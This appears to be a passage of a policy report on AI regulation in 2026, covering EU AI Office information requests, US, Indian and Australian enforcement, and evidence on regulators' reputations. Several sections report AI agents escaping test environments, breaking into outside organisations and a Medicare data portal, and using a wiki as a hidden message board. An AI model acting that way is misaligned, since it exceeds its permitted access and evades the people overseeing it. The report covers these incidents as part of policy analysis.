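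The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Other reports give later dates because the news came out in stages. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, revealed the requests in an interview Euractiv published on 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A spokesman said the same day that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission repeated the number on 1 September.

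More than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of training data, had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Some makers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release.

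A company that ignores such a request can receive a second one and then a fine. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that companies can also be fined for false, incomplete or misleading answers. Before ordering a company to change or withdraw a model, the Commission will normally hold a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

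In the six-country experiment, hearing the organisation before deciding made almost no difference to trust, so the dialogue is unlikely to lose the office much public support. Secrecy could be a bigger problem, because the Commission didn't name the companies it had written to, so the public can't compare what it asked them with what they did afterwards.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

In July, weeks before the first requests, OpenAI said that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Yet the August requests went mainly to companies that were not already talking to the AI Office, and the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one, according to Cornelißen.

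In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report but did not say when. The date matters because the Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. He also said it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control.

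Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the 60 independent experts who advise the office held a special meeting on models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

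By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The investigations would be the first formal cases under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). As of 6 December 2026, the AI Office had not announced any fines or orders.

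Four months without a fine is not a sign of weakness, since the Irish inquiry into TikTok took more than three and a half years. The AI Office's staffing is more concerning. In June 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to the headline of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Its total staff was just over half that of Poland's data protection authority in 2022. The office can also draw on other bodies, such as the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by September was testing advanced models from both companies.

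### Does the Act cover a model that escapes a test?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. An investigation would depend on whether the exemption covers these incidents, which lawyers already dispute. If it does, the Commission has no case, however serious the consequences.

The Commission has two possible replies. First, the Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and a model that breaks into a real company's servers is acting in the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep their models inside it. Second, the Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling and using it. On this argument, the violation is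 the poor risk assessment, and the escape is evidence of it. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources described the possible case in similar terms.

The companies could also argue that the incidents they disclosed in July happened before the Commission had the power to fine anyone. That defence may fail, because the duties already applied when the incidents happened.

A defeat on any of these points would resemble Italy's case against OpenAI, in which the court never decided whether the company had broken the rules. It would also leave the EU with no obvious way to punish the type of incident that most alarmed people in 2026.

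Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to back every step from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and called for the EU to build the capacity to check them.

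### Rules and authorities still to come

Most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, do not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting 2 December 2026.

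National authorities will mostly enforce these rules. The Greek data protection authority is therefore responsible for a long list of high-risk uses but has almost no rules to enforce against them until the end of 2027. National authorities can already act on banned uses and on transparency, for example when a company passes off a chatbot as a person. But the AI Office takes over if the same company makes both the chatbot and the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). ChatGPT, the best-known product, therefore falls under the AI Office.

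The Commission's list of contact points included eight countries in March 2026. More may have an authority, but in August the Commission was still urging governments to appoint and fund theirs properly. An expert quoted by Euronews (2025) warned that the AI Act could be applied unevenly, as the GDPR had been, because some countries are more willing to enforce than others. If so, a single European figure for trust in AI regulation will hide differences between countries' enforcement records, as total fines do in data protection.

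### The United States

When Pew polled Americans in March 2025, they had more AI enforcement to judge than most people elsewhere. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition for five years because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases about deceptive claims about AI or deceptive uses of it. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000.

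In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set aside its order in another of the five cases, against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. This followed a change of government, with no change in the law. Americans' trust in AI regulators may therefore depend on who is in power because enforcement can change with the government, as well as because of party loyalty.

The FTC became more active again in 2026. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency was investigating both companies for possible violations of consumer protection law and had asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Because the FTC has no special AI law to enforce, it would have to show that the companies treated consumers unfairly or misled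 them, for instance by promising safeguards that didn't exist. It had announced no penalty by early December.

States have also passed their own laws. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). For a developer with $20 billion in sales, the maximum first fine would be 0.005% of sales, compared with 3% in the EU. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Pew's question about "the United States" covers all of these regulators, but none of the state laws was in force when Pew asked it.

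### India and Australia

India, the most trusting country in Pew's survey, had no AI law. Its data protection law dates from 2023, but the government did not adopt the detailed rules or set up the Data Protection Board, which enforces the law, until November 2025. Most of companies' duties under the law start in 2027. Also in November 2025, the government published AI guidelines that recommended relying on existing laws for the time being.

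In January 2026, after the survey, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which supervises online platforms, ordered X to remove sexual images made with Grok. Indian officials said that X had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. In February the government tightened its rules on labelling AI-generated content and removing unlawful material. Removing images within days is arguably a better outcome than most European fines have achieved. But the ministry answers to the government, so Indians who trust it on AI may simply be trusting the government.

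Australia also relies on existing laws. In December 2025 the government dropped a plan for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI. Six months later, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and the government did not find out until September 2026. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government planned tougher rules.

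In Pew's survey, 65% of Australians had trusted their country to regulate AI. The breach casts doubt on the regulators' ability to detect a serious incident, though it doesn't show that Australians were wrong to trust their officials' honesty or public spirit. A survey couldn't have picked up the problem at first, because for about three months neither the public nor the government had any reason to change its mind.

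### Trust and record side by side

The table shows Pew's figures alongside the main actions regulators took on AI before Pew's interviews. It leaves out smaller cases, and its definition of AI includes facial recognition and software that scores people.

| | Trust in own country on AI, early 2025 | Main enforcement on AI before the interviews | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | None under an AI or data protection law | Nothing to judge |
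| Germany | 70% | Hamburg told Clearview to delete one man's data, 2021 | No wider order followed |
| Netherlands | 68% | Fines on the tax office, 2021, and Clearview, 2024 | Clearview: no payment reported |
| Australia | 65% | Order to Clearview, 2021 | Regulator stopped pursuing it, 2024 |
| Hungary | 56% | Fine on a bank, 2022 | Order to stop analysing emotions |
| Spain | 55% | Fine on Mercadona, 2021 | Paid; trial ended |
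| Sweden | 55% | Fine on the police, 2021 | Order to train staff |
| Poland | 53% | Inquiry into ChatGPT, opened 2023 | No decision by then |
| France | 47% | Fines on Clearview, 2022 and 2023 | No payment reported |
| United States | 44% | Rite Aid ban, 2023; five deception cases, 2024 | One order withdrawn, 2025 |
| Italy | 37% | ChatGPT block, 2023; fines on Clearview, 2022, and OpenAI, 2024 | ChatGPT changed; OpenAI fine annulled, 2026 |
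| Greece | 22% | Fine on Clearview, 2022 | No payment reported |

Trust did not rise with the amount of enforcement. It was lower in Italy and the United States, which had several cases each, than in Germany and Australia, which had done little. It was highest in India, which had no enforcement record. Spain, Sweden and Hungary, which had better outcomes, were in the middle. The table is too small and the cases too different for a correlation to mean much, and regulators may act more often where companies behave worse. But the table does not support the idea that people in 2025 trusted their governments more for enforcing rules on AI.

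In several countries, public trust can't yet be compared with enforcement. India has only just started to build an enforcement record. Nigeria had no AI law when Pew did its survey, and the one Japan passed in May 2025 contains no fines. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, but the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. The comparison can't be made for the EU as a whole either, because its AI Office had no enforcement powers at the time of the survey.

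No published poll appears to have asked about trust in AI regulators since the office began enforcing. The closest evidence is that Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November 2026 partly because of worries about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that the Financial Times reported and Uuk summarises. Those surveys measured voters' worries, which may have raised or lowered their trust in regulators.

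The next poll will also be hard to interpret because Europeans heard about the escaped models and the Commission's questions in the same few weeks, often in the same news story. If trust in the EU has fallen since 2025, the incidents could be the cause even if people approved of the Commission's response. If trust has risen, people may have liked the Commission's threat to recall models without knowing that it had not yet ordered anything.

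## Evidence on influence through reputation

Companies may change their behaviour before a regulator has punished anyone if they believe it will. The AI Office had announced no fines by early December 2026, yet dozens of model makers had already published documents that the AI Act requires. The best-known account of how an agency's reputation can help it regulate comes from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who with Krause defined reputation as beliefs about an agency held by a network of audiences. He developed this account in a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the country.

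### How the FDA's reputation gave it power

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. While she held up the application, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children abroad. American newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962. In October Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe before selling it.

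Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, describes the FDA as having a warm public image as a protector of patients, a reputation for scientific accuracy, and a much fiercer image among drug companies. He argues that its power and reputation reinforce each other. Companies take the FDA's opinions seriously because it can veto any new drug, and its good reputation has made politicians more willing to let it keep the veto.

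In an interview for Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), Carpenter divided the agency's power into three kinds. Directive power lets it order companies to do things, such as change how they make a drug. Gatekeeping power comes from its veto. Conceptual power lets it shape how other people think about drugs. For example, FDA officials helped establish the three-phase sequence of clinical trials that researchers now use around the world.

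Much of the FDA's gatekeeping power doesn't show up in official records, because companies drop drugs they expect the agency to reject. Suppose a last round of trials would cost $100 million and an approved drug would earn $400 million. A company that puts the chance of approval at 30% expects to earn $120 million and goes ahead. If it thinks the FDA has become stricter and lowers its estimate to 20%, it expects $80 million and abandons the drug, so the FDA never rules on it.

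Several audiences had to believe in the FDA for this to work. Companies had to expect it to reject weak applications. Courts had to accept its scientific judgement when companies sued, as the Supreme Court did in 1973 when it upheld the agency's rules on what counts as evidence that a drug works. Regulators in dozens of countries, including Brazil, Egypt, India and Japan, modelled themselves on the FDA or defined themselves against it. The public's opinion mattered less directly. Carpenter said in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (Harvard Gazette, 2010) that people believe the agency has kept them safe, but most never deal with it. Their good opinion helped because politicians, doctors and companies invoked the FDA's image as a protector to win their own arguments.

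Carpenter's evidence is historical, so it can't show how much the FDA would have achieved with the same legal powers and a worse reputation. The FDA is also unusual because it can keep a product off the market. Carpenter stresses the difference between regulators with that power and those that can act only after release. Makers of general-purpose AI models don't need the AI Office's approval before release, so an AI company has less reason than a drug company to guess what its regulator will think.

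### One press release and 210 inspections

Economists have measured the effect of publicity more precisely in workplace safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts made 75,000 inspections in 2016, when their rules covered 8 million workplaces. In 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. The releases went to local newspapers and the trade press.

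*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used OSHA's penalty cutoffs for issuing press releases as a natural experiment. A factory with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If workplaces near the first factory become safer than those near the second, publicity is the likely reason. OSHA had not announced the cutoffs, so employers could do little to aim for a penalty just below them.

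After OSHA issued a press release about a penalty, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that a direct inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by up to 48%, so news of a neighbour's penalty seems to have influenced employers more than an inspection of their own. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from one press release. The effect weakened with distance but extended up to 50 kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, and fewer workers were hurt.

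It's less clear that OSHA's own reputation caused the improvement. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) suggested that managers might conclude OSHA was more likely to catch them, or might fear what workers and customers would do after bad publicity. Workplaces improved only in areas where trade unions were strong. If managers had become more afraid of inspectors, those in areas with weak unions should have responded too. The threat seems to have come mostly from workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay.

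Johnson's draft cites more direct evidence about a regulator's reputation. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied inspections by the US Environmental Protection Agency and found that those ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state. Inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. They concluded that companies learned how tough the regulator was only from inspections that led to fines.

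### What British fines did to share prices

Publicity can also cost a company money directly. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) studied penalties that the UK's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange announced between 2001 and 2011. At the time, the authorities normally kept cases private until they were over, then announced the offence, the fine and any compensation together. This made the effect on the share price easier to measure than in the United States, where news of a case can come out over years.

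Armour and colleagues started with 83 penalties on listed companies or their subsidiaries and dropped those where news had leaked or something else had happened to the company that week. For the remaining 40, they compared the share price over three days with what the wider market's movements would predict. They subtracted the fine and compensation from any fall beyond that prediction and treated the rest as the loss of reputation.

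| Average, as a share of the company's value | Change in share price | Fine | Compensation | Change left after fine and compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | −2.31% |
| Others harmed (14 cases) | +0.24% | 0.19% | None | +0.43% |
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | −1.41% |

For a company worth £10 billion, the average case would mean a fine of £15 million, compensation of £12 million and a further loss of £141 million, which is about nine times the fine, or about five times the fine and compensation together. The paper's conclusion gives the loss as nine times the fine and compensation combined, which doesn't match its table.

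The extra loss appeared only when the company had harmed its customers or investors. Companies that had failed to stop money laundering, or had harmed people who did no business with them, suffered no clear fall at all. This makes sense if the loss reflects customers who leave and investors who demand better terms, since neither group has much reason to react when a stranger is the victim. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues conclude that fines for harming outsiders should be much larger, because the market won't add to them.

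Many of the AI harms that worry people fall on outsiders rather than a company's customers, such as the people in Clearview's database, people depicted in fake sexual images, and organisations whose servers a model breaks into during a test. An announcement by an AI regulator about such harms might therefore do the company little damage beyond the fine. But if a chatbot leaked its own users' conversations, a finding against its maker could cost the company far more than the fine.

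The estimate also depends on which cases are included. When Armour and colleagues restored most of the cases they had dropped, bringing the sample to 80, the average fall shrank to 0.92% and was no longer statistically significant on one of their two tests. The size of the fine didn't predict the size of the reputational loss, so regulators can't increase that loss by imposing a larger fine.

The evidence on data protection is self-reported. In a survey by noyb, 67.4% of data protection professionals said a fine on their own company would influence its decision makers to comply better, and 61.5% said the same of fines on other organisations. If that is right, most of a fine's influence is on companies that never pay it. But noyb campaigns for more fines, and privacy staff have reason to say that fines matter because the threat helps them get a budget. Johnson's draft mentions a similar survey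 of 233 manufacturers by Thornton and colleagues (2005). Manufacturers that could recall more penalties on other companies were more likely to have improved their environmental performance, though companies that already cared about compliance may have followed the news more closely.

All of these effects followed actual enforcement. OSHA's press releases described inspections that had ended in large penalties, and the British announcements came after the regulator had established misconduct. None of the studies tested the effect of publicity for an agency with no penalties to report.

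### The Brussels effect

A regulator can also influence companies and governments outside its own territory. Bradford, the legal scholar who helped build the index of competition laws, calls the EU's version of this the "Brussels effect". Companies that want to sell in Europe adopt EU rules, then find it simpler to follow them everywhere.

She sets five conditions. The market must be too large for companies to abandon, the regulator must have the capacity to write and enforce rules, and the rules must be stricter than elsewhere. The rules must also target people or things that can't move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Lastly, it must be impractical or too expensive for a company to run one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

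AI may fail the last condition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) describes two opposing views. According to Christoph (2026), companies that rebuilt their data systems for the GDPR had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries, but an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork. For example, it could send European customers a full risk assessment and others a short summary. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself. Retraining and testing a separate European model would cost far more than writing a second set of documents, so companies that sign the code would tend to apply its measures worldwide.

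Both could be right, but about different duties. A company can easily confine documents such as a summary of training data to Europe, but not the way it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests. The Brussels effect would then be strongest for the rules that only the AI Office enforces.

### How far the AI Act has travelled

When the EU adopted the AI Act, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, said the Act "can set a global standard for AI regulation", according to *Brussels effect or experimentalism*. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* separates the Act's effect on companies from its effect on other countries' laws, and the evidence so far differs between the two.

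For companies, the most quoted figure comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined what 2,973 companies disclose about AI. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU. American companies were the largest national group among these, at 35%. But only 13% of all companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act. The number of companies outside the EU that cited it is therefore about

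2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

or 3% of the sample. Many of them may have been preparing for a legal duty, since the Act covers any company that sells AI systems in the EU. A bank in New York that cites the Act because it has customers in Paris is obeying a law that applies to it. The Brussels effect in Bradford's sense would require it to treat its customers in Chicago the same way, and a citation can't show that. In an opinion article for The Brussels Times, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a contributor notes that some American companies have responded to other EU rules by changing only their European services.

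Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected the effect on companies to be strongest for large US technology companies with high-risk systems. Nobody can check that forecast yet, because the high-risk rules do not apply until the end of 2027.

Few governments have copied the Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, identifies Peru as the clearest imitator and describes similar bills in Canada and Brazil as stuck. South Korea borrowed the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency but left out its pre-sale checks and set a maximum fine of 30 million won, about €21,000. The EU's maximum fine for banned uses is 7% of worldwide turnover, or €1.4 billion for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

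Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer, including the EU, as of July 2026. Sixteen addressed at least three of four subjects: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required model developers to have their models evaluated. Other governments seem to have adopted the EU's topics but not its obligations.

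### Being needed and being trusted

The Brussels effect doesn't require anyone to trust the EU, since a company may think the EU's rules are foolish but follow them because it wants European customers. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticises accounts of the Brussels effect for treating compliance as approval, when companies may only be managing risk. Carpenter makes a similar distinction about the FDA. Drug companies everywhere obey it because they make most of their profits in the United States, but foreign regulators also copy its methods because they respect it. He told *Pharmaceutical Executive* that the FDA's market-based influence would shrink as other countries' drug markets grew.

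Influence through market access also depends on how much the other side can retaliate. When the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that the changes did not go far enough and tied relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to further digital reforms, according to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*. The EU would have faced the same threat even if everyone had trusted it to regulate AI well.

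Public trust abroad doesn't seem to decide which countries copy the EU's AI rules either. In a Pew survey, Poushter and colleagues found that majorities in Australia, Canada, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with about a third or fewer in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Yet Brazil has come closer than most countries to adopting a law like the AI Act, and Australia dropped its plan for mandatory safeguards. The link between trust and copying holds better in Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft duties for AI providers are among the most demanding that Schwab and colleagues found. The trust that matters here is that of officials and legislators, whom Pew did not survey separately.

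### Foreign regulators and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has influenced other countries' aviation regulators because they trusted it, and that trust lasted longer than the performance behind it. Boeing is an American company, so the FAA certifies its aircraft first. Other authorities could repeat all the tests, but for decades they mostly checked selected points and accepted the FAA's findings on the rest. An agreement between the EU and the United States, in force since 2011, made this routine. It worked well because FAA-certified aircraft were very safe.

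In March 2017 the FAA and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, both approved the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down if a sensor showed it pointing too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing had made it more powerful late in the design and left it out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and an international panel of aviation authorities later found that the FAA had received only fragmented information about MCAS.

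A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the model keep flying, though its analysis estimated that about 15 more would crash over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. Foreign regulators followed its lead. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

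China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 10 March 2019. The FAA said that same day that the aircraft was still airworthy, but EASA and dozens of other authorities grounded it anyway. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. In November 2020, the FAA cleared a modified version to fly. EASA, which had run its own review and test flights, took another ten weeks to agree, and China took more than a year.

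The FAA's reputation did harm between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because its record gave other authorities good reason not to ask the harder questions they might otherwise have asked. The FAA lost that reputation suddenly, and foreign regulators were ignoring its explicit advice within days of the second crash. It kept its power over Boeing, which still needed its certificate to sell aircraft in the United States, but it lost much of its influence over whether other regulators considered an aircraft safe.

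EASA could reach its own view because it employed engineers and test pilots who could examine an airliner. It had trusted the FAA but kept the ability to check its work, though it had used that ability too little. If a government relies on another country's tests of an AI model and has nobody able to repeat them, then after an accident it would have to either keep trusting those tests or block the model without knowing what was wrong.

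### What has moved AI companies without fines

How AI companies respond to voluntary government requests depends on how demanding the request is and whether the law backs it. The EU's AI Pact invites organisations to prepare early for the AI Act, and 3,265 companies and organisations had joined by December 2025. Just over 230 of them, about 7%, had pledged to take concrete steps before the legal deadlines, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025). Joining requires little and gives access to webinars, whereas a pledge gives outsiders something to check.

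The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies that sign it get an accepted way to show that they are obeying the Act. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI aligned with parts of it to keep their access to the European market. Meta refused to sign. Because companies were responding to a coming law, the code provides little evidence of what goodwill alone can achieve.

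Summaries of training data give a better measure, because outsiders can count them. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin report in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that many more companies published summaries as the AI Office's power to fine them took effect. They found 39 and thought about 20 were missing, so about two-thirds of the expected summaries existed before the AI Office had sent its first formal request.

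The researchers judged the summaries poor, mostly grading them C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Most companies said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version, and none listed the websites they had crawled themselves, though the official template calls for such a list. Only one Chinese company had published anything. The approaching start of enforcement seems to have led companies to publish a document, which anyone can see, but not to fill it with information that only a regulator with investigative powers could verify. The grades reflect the researchers' own reading of the Act, and some companies may dispute that they owed a summary for every model.

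Government testing institutes are the clearest example of influence through reputation, since most of them can't order anything. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every government evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal right to demand a model, but companies choose to give it access and get skilled testing in return. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day.

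That fix required little of OpenAI, and its customers would have been the victims, so the company had its own reasons to act, as did the British banks whose shares fell. A harder test would be a finding that required a company to delay an important model for months because of risks to people who don't use it. No institute has publicly persuaded a company to do this through its reputation alone.

Publishing findings can still help where regulators have enforcement powers. According to Schwab and colleagues, the UK institute reported in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people in 19 cases across ten test runs. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own incidents the same month, and the AI Office was questioning both companies by the autumn. The institute could not have opened a case itself, but it has the expertise to give other authorities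 evidence they would struggle to produce.

### How long a reputation lasts

Reputation can help a new regulator during large investigations, which take years, because a company that expects a fine at the end may behave well throughout. It also lets a small staff oversee more companies, since inspectors don't have to visit those that comply out of caution. Companies that respect an agency may tell it about problems early, which would be foolish if they thought it incompetent or vindictive.

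However, companies know an authority's enforcement record far better than the public does. A Dutch citizen may never learn that an authority fines almost nobody, but the lawyers who advise companies track its cases. They also know of offences that went unpunished, because some of the offenders are their clients.

An invented example shows how quickly a regulator could lose its reputation. A company with sales of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million under the AI Act, and complying would cost it €100 million a year. It thinks the AI Office is equally likely to be strict or lenient. A strict office would fine a given offender in 50% of years and a lenient one in 5%. Each year, the company watches a rival it knows is breaking the rules.

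| Years in which the rival escaped a fine | Chance that the office is strict | Chance of a fine next year | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27.5% | €165 million |
| 1 | 34% | 20.5% | €123 million |
| 2 | 22% | 14.8% | €89 million |
| 3 | 13% | 10.7% | €64 million |

At first the company complies, because the fine it expects is larger than the cost of obeying. After two years without a fine, it stops complying. If the office fines the rival in the third year, the chance that the office is strict rises to 73% and the expected fine to €228 million. The company would then comply again, and would stop only after four more years without a fine.

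Real companies also care about their customers and staff, and fines don't always reach the maximum. Delays in collecting fines lower their value further, as the unpaid Irish fines show. But the example shows why a regulator's reputation can influence companies for a while without enforcement, and why one well-chosen case can benefit the regulator beyond its direct effect on the offender.

Postponing rules may have a similar effect to a year with little enforcement. Funcas (2026), a Spanish research foundation, warned that announcing a far-reaching AI law and then delaying it would damage the EU's credibility. Companies that spent money preparing for August 2026 now know that those that waited were better off, and may wait next time. But the delay could protect the EU's reputation if the alternative was enforcing rules nobody was ready to apply, since losing the first cases would be worse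 than starting late.

A regulator can lose its reputation among insiders when staff leave. In Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a former employee of the FDA's drug centre describes losing count of the colleagues who left over several months, and rereads Carpenter to ask whether the agency's reputation can recover. Drug companies will notice when experienced reviewers leave, because they deal with them every week, but patients may go on trusting the FDA's approval for years, as airlines and passengers trusted the FAA's.
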